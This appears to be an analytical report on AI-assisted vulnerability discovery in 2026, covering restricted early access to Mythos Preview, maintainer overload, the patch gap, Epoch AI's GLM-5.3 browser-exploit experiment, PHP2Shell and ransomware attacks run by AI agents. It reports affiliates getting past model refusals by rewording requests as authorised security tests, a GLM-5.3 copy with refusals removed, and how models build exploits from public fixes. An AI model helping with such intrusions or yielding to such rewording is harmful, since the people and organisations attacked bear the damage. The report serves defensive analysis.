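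Anthropic's reports were better received at OpenSSL, whose encryption software is used by much of the internet. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation as saying the reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner and judged only one invalid, although 11 were duplicates of known issues or other findings.

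curl may be an unusually hard place to find new flaws. People and AI tools search it every day, and AISLE had already scanned it. A less closely examined project might get more from the same scan.

### Mozilla and Microsoft

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Its graph shows 20 to 30 fixes a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, so Mozilla fixed about as many bugs in April as in the previous 14 months combined.

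| Source of the bugs fixed in April | Fixes |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in the first row as high severity, which means an attacker might be able to use them when someone does something ordinary, such as visiting a web page. One of these bugs alone would not necessarily let an attacker take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website inside a restricted process that usually takes several bugs to escape.

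Microsoft later fixed a much larger number of flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reported that the company fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Some of Microsoft's engineers may have found these flaws with Mythos Preview in the spring. But the fixes came at least a month after the release of GLM-5.3, too late for anyone who had already needed protection from exploits built with that model.

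### What small projects lack

Before Mozilla had Mythos Preview, it already had a system for handling bugs and ran large numbers of automated tests on Firefox. Its engineers connected the AI models to that system. A model had to produce a test that made Firefox fail, which removed most false alarms before a person saw them. The system then discarded duplicates and sent each bug to the right engineers. Over 100 people contributed code to the fixes, and Mozilla could decide for itself when to release them.

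curl's security team had seven members in September 2025, when Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described three or four reports a week as the normal load. During one stretch in October 2026 the project received about ten a day, he wrote in *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. That is roughly 20 times as many. These reports came from many people and companies, so Anthropic was responsible for only a small part of the flood.

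A small team may fix flaws as quickly per person as a large one. Mozilla's 423 fixes came to about four per contributor in a month. curl's mid-October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities after six weeks of work, or three to four for each of the team's seven members, although other people also wrote some of the fixes. According to *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026, Stenberg also had to apply 55 patches to older versions of curl that people still use. The main difference was that Mozilla could assign far more people to the work.

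AI can both find flaws and write fixes, but maintainers still have to check the fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of either model's repairs were complete. The models often blocked one way of reaching a flaw but left another open, or changed how the program behaved in normal use. The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws, so the models would probably do better on simple ones.

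A carefully checked report takes less of a maintainer's time. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks every finding and attaches a proof before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. These went to 15 projects, about eight each. Anthropic's average is similar, at seven or eight per project, so the average number of reports per project can't be the only reason its rate of fixes is much lower. The choice of projects and the time since each report could also explain part of the difference.

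### Requests to slow down

The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down said they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic now agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and projects can pause OSS Scanner. *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

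curl went further and stopped keeping most flaws secret. Since 26 October it has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and that the project had to act to survive. The change gives curl more helpers, but attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix exists.

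Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. The company argues that flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days, because it increasingly sees other people find the same ones. It also gave maintainers 30 more days to deal with serious flaws already past the old deadline, after which it will publish them.

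A deadline may persuade a company to move engineers onto a repair, but a volunteer project may have no engineers to spare. If its maintainers miss the deadline, the flaw is published before users have a fix. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by including a suggested patch where it can, and it allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

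### Which fixes early access produced

Early access contributed to a fix only if defenders would otherwise have made it later or not at all. In the clearest case, Firefox, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in April, but that is an upper limit on what early access contributed. Mozilla had already found serious bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, and was also improving its system for guiding the models. With the improved system, Opus 4.6 would probably have found some of the 308.

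Even without Mythos Preview's share, Mozilla would have fixed about 115 security bugs in April, well above its totals for February and March. Publicly available models and more outside reports were already speeding up repairs.

The 421 open-source fixes that Anthropic knew of in August are also an upper limit. Its dashboard includes flaws that other Claude models found, and it goes back to November 2025, before Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. It also includes flaws that others fixed without Anthropic's help. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

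Early access made almost no difference in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person. Mythos Preview had found one in its first search. This supports AISLE's argument that good tools and skilled staff matter more than the newest model.

Microsoft's October total can't be divided in this way because the company credited language models in general. Anthropic says its staff have fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but that total can't be divided this way either, because the company has not said how serious the issues were or which model found them.

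The partners' private fixes could easily outnumber all those on the public record. If they fixed only a tenth of the 10,000 serious flaws they had found by 22 May, that would be 1,000 fixes, more than the known Firefox and open-source fixes combined.

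## The delay between a published fix and a protected user

A software fix protects only the people who install it, and it can show everyone else where the flaw was. In early 2026, a published fix took about three weeks to reach Firefox users and often months to reach company systems. By October, a downloadable AI model could turn a published fix into a working attack in less than two days.

The several hundred fixes that defenders published during the lead therefore also carried a risk. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, of which attackers would have found five on their own within a year. Defenders use their head start to fix all 100, and nine in ten users install the fixes promptly. Those users are now safe from all five. The other tenth may be worse off than before, because attackers can study the fixes and learn about all 100.

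### Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview

Working back from a fix to an exploit used to take experts a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives earlier examples. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published its fix, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

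Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much faster AI models could do this. They gave the models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs on web pages. For each fix, a model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the repair. It had no internet access and did not see the private bug report. An exploit counted only if it read a secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach and failed against the repaired version.

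The researchers also chose 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs, the form a computer runs. The models also had Microsoft's short public notes on each flaw. To succeed, an exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

| Results for Mythos Preview | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
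| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger to cause a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of the working exploits | not given | $15,700, or about $2,000 each |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla released the repaired version 18 days after the fix for the first of those flaws became public, so an attacker with the model could have had an exploit for almost all that time.

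Publicly available models did much worse, even with their safeguards off. Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. So in June this ability was still largely restricted to Anthropic and the organisations it had chosen.

The Windows results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which fixes to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated unlikely. A company that puts off such fixes is relying on ratings made with human attackers in mind.

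None of the 16 exploits was a complete attack on a stranger's computer. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the restricted process that contains each website in the real browser. Mozilla says flaws that let an attacker escape that process are notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker must still find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The researchers also told the models which code changes fixed security flaws, information Mozilla does not announce in advance.

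### Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3

Epoch AI's experiment in October removed two of these limits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 against the complete Firefox browser and made the model work out for itself which changes mattered. It received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on that version's release day. According to Cornelißen (*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026), the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then gave it no further help.

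The goal was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 achieved this against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, which included running early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also need some preparation, but could avoid much of the cost by copying an existing set-up.

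Mozilla had tried to disguise the fixes by describing them in the public code as ordinary improvements, but GLM-5.3 still identified them. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had presented it as a security exercise.

The attacks on the latest versions needed two flaws, one with a published fix that had not yet reached users and another that Mozilla did not know about. GLM-5.3 found the unknown flaw again in every attempt. Mozilla repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which Epoch AI expects to make similar attacks substantially harder. Delivering the published fix sooner would also have stopped the attacks, since they depended on both flaws.

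Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on Chrome, but GLM-5.3 did not succeed against it. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might have succeeded. They noted that early benchmark data suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be stronger at this kind of work.

### A deadline measured in days

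The two experiments are too different to show whether GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting fixes, but they show how quickly the ability spread. In June the public versions of Anthropic's models could rarely do it, and by late October anyone could download a model that, for about the price of a laptop, attacked a complete browser.

In Anthropic's sample, the median Firefox fix was public for 19 days before its release. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, even a user who updates on release day is exposed for 17 days. Epoch AI set the two-day limit, and a real attacker could be faster.

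Closed models are already doing this on a larger scale. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). If open models follow at the usual lag, attackers could download one with similar abilities by mid-2027. Linux runs most web servers and many routers, and some of these machines get updates far more slowly than browsers do.

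### How soon attackers use known flaws

Attackers now most often break into networks by exploiting flaws. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of the breaches in its 2025 data began this way, more than with stolen passwords. Estimates of how soon attackers use a flaw range from a week before the fix to almost three months after publication, because they measure different things.

The earliest figure comes from Mandiant and its parent company, Google, which found that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative average means that many attacks began before a fix existed. It is therefore weak evidence of how quickly attackers can use a fix to work out an exploit, and installing fixes faster would not have prevented those first attacks.

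In the third quarter of 2026, attackers began exploiting flaws an average of three days after publication, and within a week in 71% of cases, according to the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). These figures cover only 43 serious flaws that attackers had newly begun to use.

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws of any age for which the first evidence of an attack appeared in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The spread of these times matters more than the median.

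| Time from publication to first known attack | Flaws | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: attacked on or before publication day | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years | 93 | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11% |

A company that installed every fix within a month would have been protected against about 62% of these flaws before the first known attack. For another 15%, the attack might have come before the company installed the fix. Attackers began using 30% of the flaws only after a year or more, so a machine without updates becomes more dangerous to run as it ages.

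These figures mostly describe attackers who did not have a model like GLM-5.3. VulnCheck's data end in June, and Rapid7's quarter includes only about a month after the release of the weights. The figures also leave out flaws with no known attack, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded only 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 published.

### Software that updates itself

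Browsers are close to the best case for defenders. Firefox downloads fixes in the background, and the user only has to restart it. Even so, browser updates take time to reach users. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced in August that Chrome 152, with 327 security fixes, would roll out over the following "days/weeks".

Google may keep its bug reports private until most users have updated. This protects users less than it used to, because Chrome's code changes are public and GLM-5.3 recognised security fixes in Firefox without seeing the bug reports.

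Company computers can get fixes nearly as quickly if a service manages their updates. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of enrolled machines, and it forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those machines received the update.

### Company systems that need testing and downtime

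Most business software takes much longer to update. An update can break a program the company depends on, so staff test it first and then wait for a time when they can shut the system down.

The credit-rating company Moody's found that companies took a median of 87 days to install fixes for flaws that attackers were known to use, and 107 days for other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data date from February 2026, so they give a fair idea of how quickly companies installed fixes just before the lead began.

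At that speed, a company needed fixes very early in the lead. The 107-day figure applies because attackers did not yet know about most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. A typical company needed to receive a fix by 13 May to have an even chance of installing it by 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. That left Anthropic's partners five weeks from the April announcement to find the flaw, write the fix and release it.

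Other surveys give different times but also find long delays. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix them fully rose from 32 days to 43.

The security company Qualys supplied data for that study. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that companies in Qualys's records closed a flaw a median of nine days after detecting it, about as fast as the year before. But the number of cases, each one flaw on one machine, grew by 78% to 527 million. The share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%, and 9% had no prospect of a repair soon. Qualys sells tools that automate this work, so it has an interest in describing manual repair as hopeless. Still, its figures suggest that the backlog comes more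 from a shortage of capacity than from slow responses, and AI models that find more flaws will add to it.

*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old, in data on 1,293 firms from the security company Detectify. This figure makes the delay look worse than it is because it excludes flaws that firms have already fixed. If a firm fixes nine flaws in a week and leaves the tenth open for years, it has fixed most of its flaws quickly, but a later count of its open flaws will include only the tenth.

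### Devices that rarely or never get updates

Factory controllers, medical devices and internet-connected appliances often have fixed maintenance periods or depend on a manufacturer that has stopped issuing updates. The patch gap for these devices may last until they are thrown away. The gap is somewhat shorter for phones and home routers, but Epoch AI is particularly worried about them because their updates often take weeks or months.

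Old equipment at the edge of a company's network, such as routers and the gateways that let staff connect from home, is an especially attractive target. It has to accept connections from the internet. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reported that companies had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in such equipment. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that these devices typically lack the software companies use to detect intruders, so an attacker who gets in can stay for a long time.

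### Faster releases and private fixes

Releasing more often is the most direct way to shorten the delay for software that updates itself. The table shows the average number of days a user is exposed if fixes become public at random times, each fix ships in the next release, and attackers need two days to build an exploit. These assumptions are invented, and real fixes often wait longer because they go through test versions first.

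| Days between releases | User installs at once | User installs five days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| 14 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Weekly releases remove most of the exposure for users who install updates promptly. For users who install them late, getting them to install sooner helps much more than moving from weekly to twice-weekly releases.

More frequent releases leave less time to test each one, so more mistakes will reach users, who also have to restart more often. Google is trying to make restarts less disruptive with a way of updating Chrome that keeps tabs open, according to Lilly (2026), in *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates*.

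The lead was long enough for the two large browser makers to make this change. By June Mozilla had moved its small Firefox releases from monthly to roughly weekly. Lilly reported in July that Google was moving to two Chrome updates a week, though Ament and colleagues described both browsers as updating weekly in October. Moon (2026) reported in September, in *Chrome will now release updates every two weeks*, that Google had also moved to a new full version of Chrome every two weeks. Such a schedule would be much harder for a volunteer project without automated testing.

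Keeping a fix private until it ships would eliminate the first part of the delay. Epoch AI recommends this, and also advises developers against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. A project could adopt both rules within weeks. But outside volunteers couldn't review or test the fixes before release, which is a serious loss for open-source software. curl publishes fixes for its minor flaws before release because it needs outside help more than secrecy.

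A private fix also stays secret only until it is released. Anthropic's Windows test shows that a capable model can work from the compiled program, so attackers still have a chance against everyone who has not installed the fix.

### Remedies for slower systems

Automatic installation shortens the rest of the gap. A company can switch it on in a day if the software already has the feature, but it can then no longer test updates first, and one faulty update could stop all its machines at once. Most companies would probably accept that risk for browsers and office computers sooner than for a hospital's patient records. Manufacturers would need longer than the lead to add automatic updates to devices that lack them, and can't add them to some older hardware at all.

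For systems that still need testing, companies can speed up only the most important fixes. Garrity notes that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now recommends installing some fixes within three days, depending on signs such as known attacks or exposure to the internet. Companies can do this within a lead because it changes the order of their work more than the amount. But known attacks are a late warning, since attackers were exploiting nearly a quarter of the flaws in VulnCheck's count by the day the flaws became public.

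A company can protect an old device without repairing it by cutting it off from the internet and letting only a few other machines connect to it. This takes days or weeks for a device the company knows about. Finding forgotten devices takes longer, and isolation may prevent the manufacturer from maintaining the equipment remotely. Isolation also fails if an attacker takes over one of the permitted machines. Routers and remote-access gateways can't be isolated because they have to connect to the internet, so a company has to replace them once the manufacturer stops updating them. CISA has issued a separate directive on such equipment. A few months is enough to replace a handful of gateways, but probably not thousands of medical devices.

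Xiao and colleagues think having fewer flaws to fix is a more durable answer. Developers can rewrite important components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many of the memory errors behind browser and operating-system exploits. They can also turn on protections in the processor or operating system that block whole kinds of exploit. Neither approach removes every flaw. The protections can sometimes be ready within months, if users' hardware supports them. Rewriting is slower and can introduce new mistakes, so a team might replace one exposed component during a lead but not a whole browser.

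## What happened once comparable models could be downloaded

In the three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, AI agents did much of the work in several real attacks, but nothing like the disaster some people had forecast in April happened. Attackers probably began using about twice as many software flaws as in 2025. It is hard to tell whether the defenders' head start worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

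### The forecasts

Lambert later collected some of the April warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "it would be chaos", and thought attackers would gain access to unknown flaws in nearly all software.

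None of them said how much harm would count, or by when. The forecast in Chmura (2026), *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, is easier to check. She expected attackers to make more use of known but unpatched flaws within months. By mid-year, the security researcher Joshua Saxe was more worried about open-weight models than about Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he expected criminals to use open-weight models for partly automated break-ins and long-running scams.

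Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. Schneier had called the Mythos announcement largely publicity. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert objected that people were treating the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and were judging open weights in general by one specific danger. But he also called a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models match closed ones "a total blessing".

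### Seven quiet weeks

There was little public sign of a surge in attacks between 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights, and mid-October. The model was not hard to get or misuse. A cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, came out in September, and the programming blog jyn.dev estimated that the hardware to run it cost $5,000 to $15,000. Another group had already published a copy with the refusals removed. The blog had no hacking scores for the cheaper version but guessed that it would do about as well as the full model or slightly worse.

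These weeks are evidence against the idea that chaos would follow immediately. They are weaker evidence about the longer term because criminals need time to add a new model to their tools, and victims often take weeks to notice a break-in and longer to report it.

Some maintainers could already see that attacks were getting easier to prepare. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes one who had heard roughly what an unpublished flaw was about. His AI agents then found it, and he could have exploited it well before the fix came out. Keeping a fix private until release does not help if a rumour is enough to find the flaw.

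### PHP2Shell

On 21 October the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run any code on a web server under the right conditions. In the same week GitLab, which makes a widely used system for storing and managing code, disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). People began to talk of a "Black October".

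The evidence about AI's part in PHP2Shell is much better. Defenders found the flaws using closed models, which *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. So the disclosure that caused the most alarm that month did not result from the release of GLM-5.3.

Most of the dates below come from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

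- **2024:** A PHP developer sees the first signs of the memory problem behind one of the flaws. Nobody can find a practical way to attack it, and the security team cannot agree on a fix.
- **Earlier in 2026:** The foundation has PHP scanned with Claude Mythos.
- **11 August:** The security company Calif reports that an attacker could use the problem to run code. OpenAI reports the same underlying cause on the same day.
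- **24 August:** Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports it too.
- **28 August:** Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights.
- **20 October:** The flaws' identifiers leak, two days before the planned release.
- **21 October:** PHP releases the fixes a day early.

The maintainers therefore knew how dangerous the problem was 17 days before the lead ended, but needed another 54 days after that to release a fix. They had made the fix their top priority and eventually worked around the clock. The flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request uses, so a careless repair could have broken a lot of other software.

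Three groups reported the same cause within two weeks, which supports the assumption that similar models find similar flaws. Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI, so their two reports may not be fully independent, but Wiz used a different company's model.

The Mythos scan is less encouraging for supporters of early access, because an early search with the restricted model was not enough to get PHP repaired in time. The foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear.

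Attackers tried to exploit the flaws before the fix was released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) reports that the company's filter blocked an attempt about three and a half hours before the release. Silcock writes that by then Calif had released a video of the exploit working and another company, Chainguard, had published fixes hours early.

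Few of the attacks worked at first. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. CrowdSec saw attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. The number of new addresses stayed flat at about 130 a day, whereas it usually climbs once a reliable exploit is in circulation. CrowdSec said this was because no public exploit yet worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation.

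Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that some attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government. Flaws that AI helped to uncover therefore led to harm, but this is not evidence that the attackers used AI. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the overall situation.

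Much of the disruption came from precautions. Japanese banks went offline, and other organisations shut down servers until they could install the fix. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the month had been an emergency or an overreaction. None of the April forecasts had accounted for disruption from precautions, which affects defenders even when the attack fails.

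### AI agents in real attacks

The best-documented case involves two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, and they often leave the break-in to partners known as affiliates. The security company SOCRadar found some of these affiliates' records on an unprotected server, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions with AI models, and the campaign had targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

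A person wrote the instructions for attacking each victim and approved every step, while AI agents carried out the intrusion. The affiliates reached commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. When a model refused, they rewrote the request to look like an authorised security test. Because they used hosted models rather than private copies, better checks by the hosting companies might have stopped them.

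Their methods were mostly old. They broke in through flaws that were already public, including one from 2024, and SOCRadar thought reused passwords helped them more than anything else. In one case a single password gave them access to the victim's servers, backups and security systems. Chmura's forecast about known flaws fits these attacks well. Saxe was right about partly automated break-ins, but these criminals used hosted models instead of retraining downloaded ones.

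Evidence from the victim's side is usually thinner. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attack on a European government agency in which the intruder obtained password data and login secrets within two hours. The intruder put labelled headings between batches of commands, which makes the output easy for a model to read, and Unit 42 took this as a sign of an AI agent. Unit 42 first said the attacker got in through PHP2Shell but later withdrew that claim, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

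Another October case comes from a weaker source, Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), which is an AI-written summary of a newsletter. It reports that Microsoft blamed a breach at the software company ConnectWise on a China-aligned group that had used an open-source framework for AI-run attack tests. The group tried about 2,900 logins a minute against more than 2,250 organisations. A framework of this kind directs a separate model, so its name does not identify the model the group used.

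In November the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools by the 3AM ransomware group. Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, found that a person had carried out parts of the attack and an AI agent had carried out others. Baciu called it the first such case the company had investigated (see also Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*). On 4 December the American Bar Association said that "AI-powered malicious activity" had kept its website down for ten days, according to The Record, Martin's publication. That phrase could describe anything from a hacking agent to a flood of automated visits.

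A large share of attacks now involve AI in some way. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives the largest figure, but the link could be as slight as an email written with a chatbot.

Attacks that use a downloaded model are probably underrepresented in these reports, because no hosting company can see and report them. Investigators may be able to tell that an agent was used but not which model it ran on. The scarcity of confirmed attacks using a private copy of GLM-5.3 is therefore only weak evidence that few occurred.

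### A steady share of a much larger total

By mid-November, companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Because the share stayed steady, the number of exploited flaws also doubled. At 1.4%, fewer than 50,000 flaws in 2025 would give fewer than 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 in 2026 would give about 1,400. If AI had mainly found trivial flaws that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen.

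The increase seems to have come mostly in the second half of the year. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June. These were 1.4% of all flaws, which implies a total of about 35,000 for those months. The other figures below are based on that total.

| Period in 2026 | Vulnerabilities recorded | Newly exploited | Exploited per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | about 35,000 | 495 | about 80 |
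| July to mid-November | about 65,000 | about 900, if the share held | about 200 |

The estimate for the second period is rough. The 1.4% share is the same as VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year, so it may not fully reflect the autumn. Evidence of attacks also tends to arrive months after a flaw becomes public, so the count may still miss many flaws published since GLM-5.3's release.

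The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because criminals might use one flaw against three companies and another against 30,000. The second period begins in July, nearly two months before Z.ai published the weights, so the table cannot separate the effect of downloadable models from that of closed ones.

### Lambert's prediction and his partial retreat

In early October, shortly before the PHP and GitLab disclosures, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

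He based this mainly on GLM-5.3. He wrote that it was by all measures as capable as the model that had caused the alarm, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. People who warned about open weights had in effect predicted that such models would cripple important systems, and he thought they would be wrong.

On 30 October he revisited the question and largely stood by what he had written, but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He admitted he should have defined "fine". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive new way of working, and thought "fine" was too weak a word for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted an era of instability.

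He kept several of his reasons. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and even with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, an attacker would have to get people to visit a malicious page. The trouble had so far been confined to organisations that run large digital products, and public infrastructure was still working. He had read that emergency response teams were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working as it should. He also thinks people are good at coping without a clear plan.

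Some readers objected that nobody had predicted a true disaster. Lambert replied with the April quotations and argued that what matters is how the public hears a warning. He has a good case against Wiblin, who did say "disaster", but a weaker one against Anthropic, which said only that the consequences could be severe.

Critics also disagree with him about timing. In September, jyn.dev predicted that an open-weight model as good as GPT-6 Astra would be available within about a year, bringing a high risk of successful attacks on infrastructure, perhaps including power cuts. The blog argued that defenders could find and repair flaws in that time but would struggle to get the fixes installed. A few quiet weeks after the release of a weaker model do not contradict this. Fasano and colleagues said that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased attackers' capabilities, but their tests were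 simulated and did not provide evidence of actual attacks.

A bigger problem with Lambert's argument is that his claim is about April but his evidence is from September, when defenders had had almost five months to make repairs. In early April, Firefox still contained the hundreds of flaws that Mozilla fixed later that month. If Mythos had been open, attackers would have been searching for them at the same time as Mozilla. Lambert also said in April that a delay was a blessing, which makes sense only if something useful happens during the delay.

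GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview either. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in one set of tests but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Lambert's side can answer that the head start was too small to explain the calm. Maintainers had fixed only a tiny fraction of the suspected flaws on Anthropic's open-source list by November, so most of that software was about as exposed in September as it had been in April. If attackers still did little to exploit it, the danger may have been overstated. This argument does not apply to browsers and the partners' own products, where repairs were much more extensive.

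### The missing comparison

Both sides can explain almost any outcome.

| What happens after release | If the head start helped | If it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little harm | Defenders had repaired the flaws that mattered | The danger was overstated from the beginning |
| Severe harm | The harm would have been worse without the repairs | Defenders repaired too little, or users installed the fixes too late |

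Suppose, for example, that criminals carry out 400 serious attacks in the autumn. That count alone doesn't show whether the head start helped. The head start prevented 600 attacks if there would have been 1,000 without the early repairs, but none if there would have been 400 anyway.

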